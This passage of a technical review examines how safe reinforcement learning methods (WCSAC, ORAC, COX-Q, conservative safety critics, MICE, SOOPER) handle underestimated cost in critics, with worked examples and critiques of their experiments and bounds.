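Sharing parts of the network among critics can worsen results. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried several ensembles that needed less computation, including one in which the critics shared every layer except the last. These were competitive on simple tasks but unreliable in the mazes. However, training with 64 fully separate critics was about a ninth as fast as training with one.

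Another approach, random priors, adds the output of a separate fixed, randomly initialised network to each critic. Training can cancel this random part where there is data, but the critics still differ elsewhere.

*Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) describes an ensemble with two kinds of critic, which represent the distribution of future reward differently. One kind learns probabilities for a fixed set of values, and the other learns values for a fixed set of probabilities. The two therefore tend to make different predictions for unfamiliar actions.

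Zanger and colleagues used the disagreement between critics to encourage exploration. On a grid task with a single hard-to-find reward, four such critics roughly halved the median number of unsuccessful episodes compared with other methods, including 20-critic ensembles with random priors. Versions whose critics all used the same representation did clearly worse. So did a version with diverse critics that used only their disagreement about the current action and ignored uncertainty about later states. Zanger and colleagues explain that critics trained on a shared target may all fit it closely even if it is wrong, so agreement about the current action does not show that their estimates are correct.

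*Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that disagreement among critics is a valid measure of uncertainty if the training data cover the space of possible inputs well enough. To help meet this condition, its method generates random unfamiliar actions and trains each critic to give them a value below its current estimate. A cost critic would have to be trained to give them a value above its current estimate.

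All this evidence concerns rewards. Li and colleagues suggest using random priors and diverse projections for cost critics, because they suspect that their own critics become too similar on unfamiliar actions, but they leave testing this to future work. Even if these techniques work for costs, they would mainly help with actions that are missing from the buffer. If the buffer contains 50 examples of an action and none of them incurred its rare cost, training on those examples would tend to make even diverse critics all predict zero cost.

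## Experiments with critics that learn the distribution of costs

An ordinary cost critic estimates the average future cost of each action, while a distributional critic estimates how likely each possible future cost is. Papers on constrained learning often present distributional critics as a remedy for both rare but very high costs in a random environment and errors in the critic itself. Knowing the distribution clearly helps with rare high costs. Its effect on critic error is less direct, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

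### Quantile critics and CVaR

Suppose an action leads to a total cost of 5 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05. Most distributional cost critics represent the distribution by its quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that the cost stays at or below with probability τ. A critic with quantiles at 20 evenly spaced levels from 0.025 to 0.975 should estimate 5 for the lowest 19 and 60 for the highest. These 20 estimates average 7.75, which is the mean cost.

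The critic learns the quantile at each level τ by minimizing a penalty of τx when the training target is x above the estimate and (1 − τ)x when it is x below. At τ = 0.9, underestimating by 1 is penalized nine times as much as overestimating by 1, so the estimate settles where about 90% of the targets lie below it. Quantile critics still bootstrap, so they can pass errors back from state to state as ordinary critics do.

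Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the highest quantiles. For the worst fraction p of outcomes,

CVaR_p = average of the quantiles between levels 1 − p and 1.

The worst tenth corresponds to the top two of the 20 quantiles, 5 and 60, so CVaR is their average, 32.5. With p = 1, CVaR is the mean. A risk-averse algorithm uses the CVaR estimate in place of SAC-Lagrangian's mean in both the policy and multiplier updates. With a cost limit of 10, the action in the example has a mean within the limit but a CVaR that exceeds it.

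A tail average over whole episodes also depends on costs already incurred. Suppose two robots are in the same position, but one has a cost of 3 so far and the other a cost of 20. The worst episodes will mostly come from the second robot, but a critic whose only input is the position gives both the same estimate. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a quantile cost critic and a CVaR constraint to TD3. To account for past costs, it gives the critic an extra input that tracks the accumulated cost. The critics in the other methods below lack this input, so they estimate the tail of the future cost from each state instead of the tail of the cost of a complete episode.

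### Random costs and mistaken estimates

The margin that CVaR adds to the mean depends on how much the estimated costs vary, not on how wrong the critic is. The table shows the example with several kinds of error and an added action that has a fixed cost.

| Case | True mean | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | 7.75 | 7.75 | 32.5 |
| Every outcome estimated 4 too low | 7.75 | 3.75 | 28.5 |
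| Data lack the rare event | 7.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost always 12, estimated at 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

In the second row, the margin for randomness happens to be large enough to cover the critic's error, and the estimate stays above a limit of 10. In the last two rows, the critic predicts no randomness, so CVaR adds no margin and the action passes. Missing data are a realistic concern, since an agent that tries the action 20 times has a 36% chance of never incurring the cost of 60.

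A CVaR constraint can therefore reduce violations without making the critic more accurate, much as a lower cost limit would. An experiment to test whether distributional learning itself reduces critic error should change the type of critic but still constrain the mean cost.

### Worst-Case SAC

The first version of Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, assumed that future cost follows a normal distribution. It trained one network to estimate the mean Q_c and another to estimate the variance V, which gives

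CVaR_p = Q_c + (φ(z_p)/p)√V,

where φ is the standard normal density and z_p is the point with a fraction p of the normal distribution below it. The factor in front of √V is about 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.06 for the worst twentieth.

One experiment compared WCSAC with SAC-Lagrangian on a map with one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit with an average cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8, so the other 90% must have had almost no cost. WCSAC, which constrained the average cost of the worst tenth (the CVaR), reduced that average to 14.3 and the overall mean to 1.4, but earned a lower reward (−0.43 against 0.27). The experiment shows that a CVaR constraint is useful when costs are random, but it provides little evidence about critic error, because SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the limit set on its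 average cost.

Assuming a normal distribution can cause the critic to underestimate tail costs. In the 5-or-60 example, the standard deviation is about 12, so the formula gives 28.8 for the worst tenth, where the true value is 32.5. For the worst twentieth, it gives 32.5, where the true value is 60. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the normal distribution with an implicit quantile network, which takes the level τ as an input and returns the matching quantile. They compared the two critics on a toy problem in which episodes could end early, so that total costs fell into two clusters. Both critics met constraints on the mean, but only the quantile critic met constraints on small tails.

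Their navigation experiments separate the effect of the type of critic from the effect of the type of constraint. The cost limit was 25, and each result comes from ten training runs.

| Critic | Constraint on | Goal task: cost | Goal task: reward | Car button task: cost | Car button task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean | 40.4 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Normal | Worst half | 37.2 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 7.1 |
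| Quantile | Mean | 23.4 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 1.4 |
| Quantile | Worst half | 20.8 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 0.6 |

On these tasks, the choice of critic mattered far more than risk aversion. The version with a normal critic and a constraint on the mean, which is essentially SAC-Lagrangian, had a cost of 65.0 on the car button task. Making it risk-averse lowered the cost only to 58.5, while switching to a quantile critic and keeping the constraint on the mean lowered it to 24.0.

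The multipliers suggest that the violations came from underestimated cost. With the normal critic, they quickly settled at small values while the real cost stayed well above the limit. Yang and colleagues infer that the algorithm "mistakenly takes the policy as safe". However, they did not measure the critics' bias, and they only hypothesize that quantiles helped because quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting.

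Another possibility is that the quantile critic made an error in the opposite direction. In practice these critics use a smoothed penalty, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold κ, and Yang and colleagues warn that this can bias the estimated distribution. Take a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and let κ = 1, the value they used. Every error is then in the quadratic range, and the estimate that minimises the penalty at level τ is

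0.1τ / (0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ)).

Averaged over all levels, this gives 0.18, while the true mean is 0.1. Averaged over the worst tenth, it gives 0.70, while the true value is 1. In this illustration, smoothing makes the critic overestimate the mean of a rare cost and underestimate its tail. With a constraint on the mean, however, the agents finished just under the limit on both tasks. A large overestimate would probably have kept them well below it, so better estimates more likely explain the result. The loss of reward on the car button task was still severe.

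*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a distributional critic explicitly to correct inaccurate off-policy cost estimates. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible total costs. On two goal-reaching tasks, with four runs each, the algorithm violated the cost limit less during training than SAC-Lagrangian and earned more reward than WCSAC. The algorithm also draws several candidate actions and carries out the one with the lowest estimated cost, adds a term to the critic's loss and changes the multiplier update, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of learning the distribution.

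### Overestimated cost in the guarded maze

Being cautious about the worst outcomes can keep an agent away from a safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows this in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The cost limit of 5 applies to the worst twentieth of outcomes.

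With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's mean cost is 4.7, so an agent that considers only the mean may take it. The short route's cost in the worst 5% of episodes is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs, as expected. WCSAC found the long route in only six runs, and in three when the chance of a guard was 10%. In its failed runs, WCSAC took neither route and never reached the goal.

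The paper attributes these failures to an overestimated cost on the long route. The route's true cost is only 1 below the limit, so a small overestimate is enough to make it appear to exceed the limit. An agent that then avoids the route never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The researchers inferred the overestimate from the agent's behaviour and did not report the critic's estimates.

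Their remedy, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), changes only how the agent collects data. It trains several quantile cost critics. For each quantile, it takes the critics' mean and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, then averages the highest quantiles to get an optimistic CVaR. The agent shifts its exploratory actions towards high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates of both, while the policy trains as in WCSAC. Overestimated costs therefore no longer deter exploration where the critics disagree.

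ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight with the 10% guard. Its advantage was smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, where the limit on the average cost over the worst half of episodes was 10. That average was 8.9 for ORAC and 8.7 for WCSAC on a goal task, and 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC on a button task. Their rewards were almost equal, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

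A comparison in the paper's appendix bears more directly on critic error. The WCSAC in those Safety-Gymnasium tests was a modified one, because the original quantile version had failed to meet its constraints. The modified version computes CVaR from the formula

CVaR_p = min over b of b + E[max(0, C − b)]/p,

where C is the future cost. (In the 5-or-60 example, b = 5 gives 5 + 2.75/0.1 = 32.5.) For a fixed b this is an ordinary expectation, which the paper considers easier to optimise than a direct average of the top quantiles.

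| WCSAC version | Goal task: mean cost | Goal task: worst half | Button task: mean cost | Button task: worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantile version | 8.0 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Modified version | 5.1 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 13.0 |

On the button task, the original version was supposed to keep the cost of the worst half below 10, but even its mean cost was 14.8. A quantile critic with a risk-averse constraint can still converge to a clearly unsafe policy. It is unclear from five runs per version whether the critic underestimated the tail or the optimisation failed in some other way.

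### Safe Langevin SAC

Keswani and colleagues address underestimated tail costs by leaving the critic's estimates out of the multiplier update. Their method, Safe Langevin SAC, uses a single quantile cost critic, and its policy update penalises the critic's estimate of CVaR, the mean cost of the worst half of outcomes. The multiplier update instead uses the CVaR of costs measured in recent episodes. If ten recent episodes had costs of 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50, their mean of 19 would meet a limit of 25, but the multiplier would rise because the worst five average 34.

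They also derive a bound on the critic's error. Let δ be the root mean square error of the estimated quantiles across all levels. Then the error in CVaR_p is at most

δ / √p.

The error bound grows as the tail fraction shrinks because all of the squared error could be in the tail, and averaging over a smaller fraction dilutes it less. The bound is 1.4δ for the worst half and 3.2δ for the worst tenth. An algorithm that averages over a smaller part of the tail therefore gets a more cautious target but possibly a less accurate estimate of it.

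The bound is useful only if δ is known, and computing δ requires the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues point to the critic's training loss, which fell quickly to a low value. This is weak evidence that δ is small, because the loss compares the critic with its own targets. In the 5-or-60 example, a critic whose training data doesn't include the cost of 60 can fit that data perfectly with every quantile at 5, but its δ is still 12.3 and its error for the worst tenth is 27.5.

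Across ten tasks with five training runs each, Safe Langevin SAC kept its average cost under the limit of 25 on every task and had the lowest or joint-lowest cost on seven. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks and WCSAC on one. The advantage was clearest in locomotion. On the two-legged walking robot, Safe Langevin SAC had an average cost of 5.1 and the highest reward of the six methods, while SAC-Lagrangian's cost was 28.2 and WCSAC's was 29.1. On a goal task with a point robot, SAC-Lagrangian earned more reward than Safe Langevin SAC (15.0 versus 11.0) and stayed under the limit, though its cost was higher (20.0 versus 16.9).

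No method met the cost limit of 0.1 in a driving simulator, but Safe Langevin SAC settled at a lower cost than the others.

WCSAC also had a quantile cost critic and a constraint on the worst half, so the type of critic cannot explain the difference between the two methods. Safe Langevin SAC updates its multiplier differently and has three pairs of reward critics, trained with random noise added to their weight updates. The noise improved reward and made costs less variable, but adding it to the cost critic's updates made learning unstable.

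The ablation of the CVaR level compared constraints on the worst 20%, 50% and 75% of outcomes with a constraint on the mean. Smaller fractions led to lower costs, and the reward stayed competitive. With the constraint on the mean, costs often stayed near the limit or exceeded it. A stricter constraint would lower costs even with a perfect critic, so the trend does not show that constraining the tail corrected an underestimate. Changing the level also changed both the penalty in the policy update and the measured quantity used to set the multiplier at the same time.

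### Pooled quantiles in COX-Q

COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, combines a quantile critic with an explicit correction for underestimated cost. It adapts truncated quantile critics, a technique for reducing the overestimation of rewards. Several critics each estimate a set of quantiles, called atoms. The algorithm pools and sorts all the atoms, then removes some of the highest for rewards and some of the lowest for costs.

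Suppose two cost critics have four atoms each for the same action:

- critic A: 0, 2, 4, 10 (mean 4)
- critic B: 1, 3, 6, 14 (mean 6)

The pooled atoms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 14, with a mean of 5. Removing the lowest two raises the mean to 39/6 = 6.5, so an action that was within a cost limit of 6 now exceeds it.

CAL's margin depends on disagreement between critics, but truncation can raise the estimate even when they agree. If both critics had the atoms 0, 2, 4 and 10, their standard deviation at every quantile would be zero, but removing the lowest two of the eight pooled atoms would still raise the mean from 4 to 5.3. Truncation therefore gives some protection against errors that all the critics share, but again only if the atoms differ. If every atom is 8 and the true cost is 12, or if every atom is 0 because the data contain no costs, truncation does not change the estimate.

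Truncation also enters the training targets, so its effect can accumulate from one state to the next. This is especially dangerous when costs are rare. If an event has a 5% chance of happening at the end of a long path, and the algorithm removes the lowest fifth of the atoms at every backup, the removed atoms are all zeros. The apparent chance of the event therefore grows by a factor of 1.25 each time, and after 14 backups the event looks certain. The path in this example is deliberately simple, but it shows how a correction that suits frequent costs could make an agent avoid everything when costs are rare.

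Li and colleagues found that removing too many atoms suppressed learning in the navigation tasks. They removed cost atoms only in the locomotion tasks, where they set the number removed to 5, with 25 atoms per critic. For navigation, they kept the pooled critics but did not truncate them, and they updated the policy and the multiplier using an upper bound on CVaR.

In the two-critic example, the quantile-by-quantile means are 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 12, and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Adding one standard deviation to each mean gives 1, 3, 6 and 14, and the worst half of these averages 10, compared with a plain mean of 5. Looking only at the worst half accounts for 3.5 of the increase, and the critics' disagreement accounts for the other 1.5. The navigation version of COX-Q thus combines caution about random costs with caution about critic error, and we can't tell from its results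 which of the two made the agents safer.

### Exploration within a cost limit

COX-Q's exploration builds on ORAC's, which does not limit the cost the agent incurs while collecting data. For each exploratory action, COX-Q shifts the policy's usual action, choosing first the direction of the shift and then its distance.

Where the estimated cost is within the limit, the algorithm uses the direction that raises the optimistic reward estimate fastest. Where the estimated cost is over the limit, it starts with a direction that combines raising reward and lowering cost, weighted by λ. If that direction would reduce the estimated reward or increase the estimated cost, the algorithm switches to the closest direction that does neither. Without this correction, a large potential reward could lead the agent deeper into a dangerous area.

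How far the agent may shift its action depends on how much cost allowance remains. If the critics' mean estimate is 0.8, the limit is 1 and each unit of movement adds 0.1, the agent may move at most two units. If the estimate is already over the limit and the movement would raise it further, the distance is zero. If the critics estimated 0.6 when the correct value was 0.8, the agent could move four units, twice the correct distance. As a partial safeguard that does not rely on the critics, the algorithm also shortens its maximum step when the measured cost of recent data is too high.

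### Benchmarks and ablations

Li and colleagues ran COX-Q ten times on each of four locomotion and five navigation tasks. In locomotion, it soon reached high rewards with test costs close to zero, and it kept training costs near or below the cost limit. The paper's main text gives this limit as 5 per episode and its appendix gives 25, but the test costs would meet either limit. On the humanoid robot, none of the other methods learned to walk fast enough to risk breaking the speed limit, so their low costs there aren't evidence that their critics were accurate.

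In navigation, COX-Q's rewards matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest gains on the two tasks with a car-like robot and on box-pushing. Its costs converged below the limit after the early violations described above, as its critic's bias moved to zero. On-policy methods also kept costs below the limit but had much lower rewards.

The two variants without COX-Q's exploration strategy still earned more reward than the competing methods, so Li and colleagues credit the pooled quantile critics with most of the improvement. None of the versions changed the number of cost atoms removed or replaced the pooled quantiles with an equally large group of ordinary critics, so the experiments support the critic design as a whole but do not show how much truncation contributed. For sparse costs, where early underestimation remained, Li and colleagues suggest replaying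 informative transitions more often so that the few observed costs influence the critic more.

### Simulated driving

The driving tests used the SMARTS traffic simulator. A car had to overtake a slow vehicle, or make an unprotected left turn at an intersection or T-junction and then change lanes. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. After training, each policy drove 2,000 test runs per scenario. A run counted as a timeout if the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds.

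| Scenario | Result | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

The ORAC in this test used the same kind of pooled quantile critics as COX-Q, so the difference between their results reflects exploration. ORAC had few collisions when overtaking but 887 timeouts, which suggests that it often avoided the manoeuvre. COX-Q had about as few collisions and no timeouts. Both had roughly half as many collisions as SAC-Lag and CAL, which is consistent with a benefit from quantile critics, although they also explored differently from those two methods.

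COX-Q was less safe than CAL during training. It had 1,665 collisions and departures from the road while learning to overtake, 1,123 at the intersection and 1,794 at the T-junction, while CAL had 1,544, 739 and 1,675. ORAC had more than 3,200 in every scenario.

These results provide little evidence about truncation of cost atoms, because Li and colleagues switched it off for driving. They also provide little about calibration against a limit. The limit was so close to zero that the car's estimated cost stayed above it throughout training, so the multiplier would tend to keep rising even if the critic's estimate was well below the true cost. In the driving tests, the critic mainly had to rank safer actions above more dangerous ones.

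The comparison with CAL is also less certain than the table makes it look. Each method had only one training run, and another random seed might have changed the order. Even for fixed policies, the difference between 23 and 12 collisions over 2,000 runs has a standard error of about 6. The gap between SAC-Lag's 33 and COX-Q's 12 is more than three standard errors, so those two trained policies very probably differ. CAL also ran at a reduced rate of one update per action, so the tests did not include it as originally tuned.

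Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that its uncertainty estimates may be unreliable, because the pooled critics may give overly similar estimates for actions that the data barely cover. This would shrink the part of the navigation upper bound that guards against critic error. It would also make exploration less optimistic about unfamiliar actions, so the agent would be less likely to collect the data that could correct the critics.

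## Experiments that raise the cost target itself

CAL, by Wu and colleagues, adds its margin to the critics' finished estimates and does not change their training targets. Other methods raise the targets, so the critic itself learns a higher cost, and bootstrapping spreads the increase to earlier states. Even a small change to the target can therefore correct a large underestimate or make the agent far too cautious, and the outcome depends heavily on which states and actions get the increase.

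### Conservative Safety Critics

Conservative Q-learning is a method for learning from a fixed dataset. It guards against overestimated rewards by lowering the estimates for actions that the policy favours more than the data does. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed the sign of this penalty to raise cost estimates instead. Their critic minimises

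α(E_data[Q_c(s, a)] − E_π[Q_c(s, a)]) + ½E_data[(Q_c(s, a) − y)²],

where y is the usual target, the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. E_data averages over stored actions and E_π over the actions that the current policy would take in the same states. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with SAC's randomness bonus. Minimising the first part pushes estimates up for the policy's actions and down for the stored ones.

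The size of the push is easy to work out if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action. In a given state, let β be the proportion of stored actions that are action a, and π the policy's probability of taking it. The entry Q for that action contributes

α(β − π)Q + ½β(Q − y)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative α(β − π) + β(Q − y) to zero gives

Q = y + α(π/β − 1).

Suppose a simulated car's stored actions before a junction are 10% accelerating and 90% braking, while the current policy does each half the time. With α = 0.5, the estimates move as follows:

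| Action | Share of the data (β) | Policy's probability (π) | Change in estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.5 | +2 |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.22 |

The changes always average zero over the stored actions, but over the policy's actions they average zero or more, here +0.89. The target includes the next state's estimate, evaluated at the policy's actions, so this increase accumulates. If the increase were the same in every state, the total would approach 0.89/(1 − γ), or 89 with γ = 0.99.

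The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, not on disagreement between critics. It can therefore raise a cost estimate even when all the critics in an ensemble would agree on a low value, which CAL's margin cannot do. But it also raises estimates that were already correct, and it does not raise the estimate for an action whose cost is underestimated if the policy takes that action as often as it appears in the data.

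### A bound on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues apply the critic to tasks in which the only cost is a failure, such as a fall, that ends the episode. The cost value is then the probability of failing, and the limit d is the highest probability allowed. Each policy update is a small constrained step like CPO's. With high probability, they prove, the new policy's probability of failure is at most

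d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and δ is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the old and new action probabilities in one update. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra cost of the new policy's actions, and ε is the largest value, across all states, of the true extra cost averaged over those actions. If Δ is large enough to outweigh the last term and the sampling error, the new policy meets the cost limit.

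Their own settings make this hard to achieve. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. Because ε is unknown before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a worst case of 2, and Δ must then exceed 28. But if the true and estimated values are both probabilities between 0 and 1, Δ cannot exceed 2. To satisfy the condition, δ would have to be about 0.00005, which is about 200 times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent may still be safe without meeting it. For example, if ε were actually 0.01, a Δ of 0.14 would be enough.

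The penalty produces an overestimate Δ only if the policy differs from the data, but the last term of the bound grows with the size of the policy's change. If the buffer held only the previous policy's actions and the KL divergence were 0.01, the average of π/β − 1 over the new policy's actions would be about 0.02. With α = 0.5, one update would raise the estimate by only about 0.01 on average, before bootstrapping added to it.

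The proof also assumes that the agent takes only actions whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold, (1 − γ) times the gap between the limit d and the last measured failure rate. With a limit of 0.03, the threshold is at most 0.0003. If the last failure rate was over the limit, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass. The agent therefore draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not it passes.

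This last step strengthens the selection effect that the penalty is meant to offset. The lowest of 100 independent normal errors is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero on average. The real effect is probably smaller because candidates from the same policy resemble each other. The outcome of each action then enters the buffer, where it can correct the critic.

### Failures during training

The experiments covered two navigation tasks with traps, two in which a robot arm pushed a block, and one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Each method had four training runs per task and a failure limit of 0.03. The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward.

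The most useful comparison is with a safety critic that used disagreement among 20 networks in place of the penalty. The ensemble and CPO both eventually brought the failure rate close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. One would expect this if the ensemble's members had seen few failures and made similar mistakes, although the study does not report how similar their errors were.

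Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance with each. For the accelerating car, those values would raise the estimate by 0.2, 2 and 20. The critic's output is capped at 1, which may have hidden the difference, or the policy may have stayed so close to the data that the penalty was small in every case. The filter on actions may also have accounted for most of the performance. The three values did not include zero, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

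Despite the penalty, and even with the limit set to zero, the agents failed quite often during about the first 500 episodes of training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's large errors early on and acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold in that period.

### MICE and its memory of unsafe states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* puts the increase near places where the agent has already incurred costs. The method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It compresses each state with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and compares the agent's current state with the ten nearest stored ones. The extra cost is

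c_extra = √(sum of 0.001/(distance² + 0.001) over the ten nearest states).

If the current state matches all ten, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it falls to 0.95, and at a distance of 1 to 0.1. After normalising these values, the algorithm trains the critic towards

c + w × c_extra + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where w is a correction factor. A robot approaching a known hazard thus gets a higher cost estimate before it enters. The memory cannot warn of a hazard that the agent has never touched, so MICE does not solve the problem of rare costs that have yet to occur.

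The factor w is supposed to keep the increase in proportion to the critic's error. After each update, Gao and colleagues compare the estimate with the discounted cost of episodes from the current policy and set

new w = max(0, γⁿ(w − η × error/c_extra)),

where η is the step size, n the number of updates so far, and the error is the estimate minus the measured cost. Suppose w = 1, η = 0.1 and c_extra = 0.5. If the critic is too low by 2, the inner bracket rises to 1.4. If it is too high by 2, the bracket falls to 0.6.

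The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade out. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. Gao and colleagues' proof that the critic converges to the correct values depends on this fading, and also assumes a table of values and unlimited visits to every state and action. An ordinary cost critic converges under the same conditions, so the theorem does not show that the extra cost removes a bias. If a neural network kept underestimating costs late in training, the correction as written would fade while the error remained.

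They also bound the cost of the next policy by

d − I + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)²,

where φ is the limit on the policy's change and I is the discounted sum of extra costs, w × c_extra, that the new policy would incur. Apart from I, this is CPO's bound. Lowering the cost limit by I would improve CPO's bound by the same amount. The last term is again about 1,400ε with the settings they used, so even an ε of 0.01 adds 14. The proof also uses the true cost values throughout, so it does not cover an update based on a critic that underestimates them, the very problem that MICE addresses.

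### What the MICE ablations isolate

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. Gao and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25. They combined MICE with CPO and with PID-Lagrangian, and it reduced violations in both cases without a clear loss of reward. MICE had no violations during training on the locomotion tasks. It matched the compliance of Saute and Simmer, two methods that aim to avoid all violations, and earned more reward.

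In an appendix, Gao and colleagues compared MICE with the simplest counterpart of TD3's technique for cost critics, which is to take the higher of two critics' estimates. They ran both methods with PID-Lagrangian on goal tasks with a point robot and a car-like robot. Using two critics reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, while MICE's error was closer to zero and its policies met the constraint more reliably. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two critics' errors, the weakness of ensembles described earlier.

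The comparison also favours MICE because its correction factor uses the measured cost of episodes, while the two-critic version has no such feedback. Some of MICE's advantage may therefore come from that feedback rather than from the memory. Testing a two-critic version with a margin adjusted using the same measurements would have shown how much the memory adds.

Policies also performed worse in the ablation mentioned earlier, which replaced the extra cost with fixed constants. Gao and colleagues take this, along with the fact that there were more violations with a constant of 5 than with a constant of 3, as evidence that MICE does more than add caution.

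The extra violations may also come from how CPO uses its critic. When the current policy's cost comes from measured episodes, a uniform underestimate makes CPO's limit stricter, so a uniform increase makes it looser. If the constants were added directly to the value estimates, the agent with 5 would have been allowed more cost than the agent with 3. If they were added to the cost of every step instead, they would have raised the discounted cost by 300 or 500, far beyond the limit of 25, and CPO's updates would have aimed only to reduce cost. Either way, the constants don't match the size of MICE's own extra cost, which is normalised and fades during training. A closer control would spread the same total increase evenly over all states.

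### SOOPER's penalty for an uncertain model

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, raise the cost where the agent cannot predict what will happen next. Their method, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment and starts with a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or from stored data. While a new policy explores, the agent keeps the cautious one as a fallback. The critic estimates the fallback policy's future cost, with each step costing

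c(s, a) + p × ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state and p is a fixed weight.

Before each action, SOOPER estimates the future cost of taking that action and then switching to the fallback policy. It discounts this estimate and adds it to the discounted cost so far. Suppose the limit is 2.5, the discounted cost so far is 1.2 and the current discount is 0.5. If the estimated future cost is 2, the total is 2.2, so the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 3, the total is 2.7, which exceeds the limit, so the agent switches to the fallback policy at once.

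The proof that the penalised cost is an upper bound has two parts. First, with high probability the real environment is among the models that fit the data, so the worst of those models gives a cost at least as high as the true one. Finding the worst model is impractical, so the second part shows that the average model, with the uncertainty penalty added, gives a cost at least as high as the worst model.

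The second part requires

p = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)B/σ_noise,

where n is the number of state dimensions, B the width of the model's confidence interval and σ_noise the randomness of the environment. C is the larger of the highest cost per step and an upper bound on the kernel, a function that the theory uses to measure how alike two state-action pairs are. The formula allows for a small prediction error leading to the worst possible future. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 9, B = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, p is 7,920, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 8 to the cost of a step.

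Wendl and colleagues use this bound to prove that SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every episode with high probability. The guarantee requires a fallback policy that is safe from the start, smooth dynamics with known bounds, Gaussian noise and a well-calibrated model. It also applies to the exact value of the penalised cost. In the experiments, they trained a neural network to estimate that value by bootstrapping and used disagreement among several models in place of σ, so both the critic and the uncertainty estimate could still be wrong.

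SOOPER is less exposed to the selection effect than SAC-Lagrangian because its critic evaluates a policy that training does not change. The new policy can still shift towards actions that pass the check only because the critic underestimates their cost.

SOOPER met the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the fallback policy came from a simulator with different dynamics. The other methods started from the same policy, and SOOPER earned at least as much reward as any that also met the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the limit. Evidence from outside simulation is rare, but this experiment tested the whole system, and much of the safety may come from having a reliable fallback.

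### Whether conservatism flattens the cost map

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics raise cost estimates almost everywhere, which leaves too little difference between the estimates for safe and dangerous actions. The policy update follows the slope of the estimate, so it gets little information about which direction is safer.

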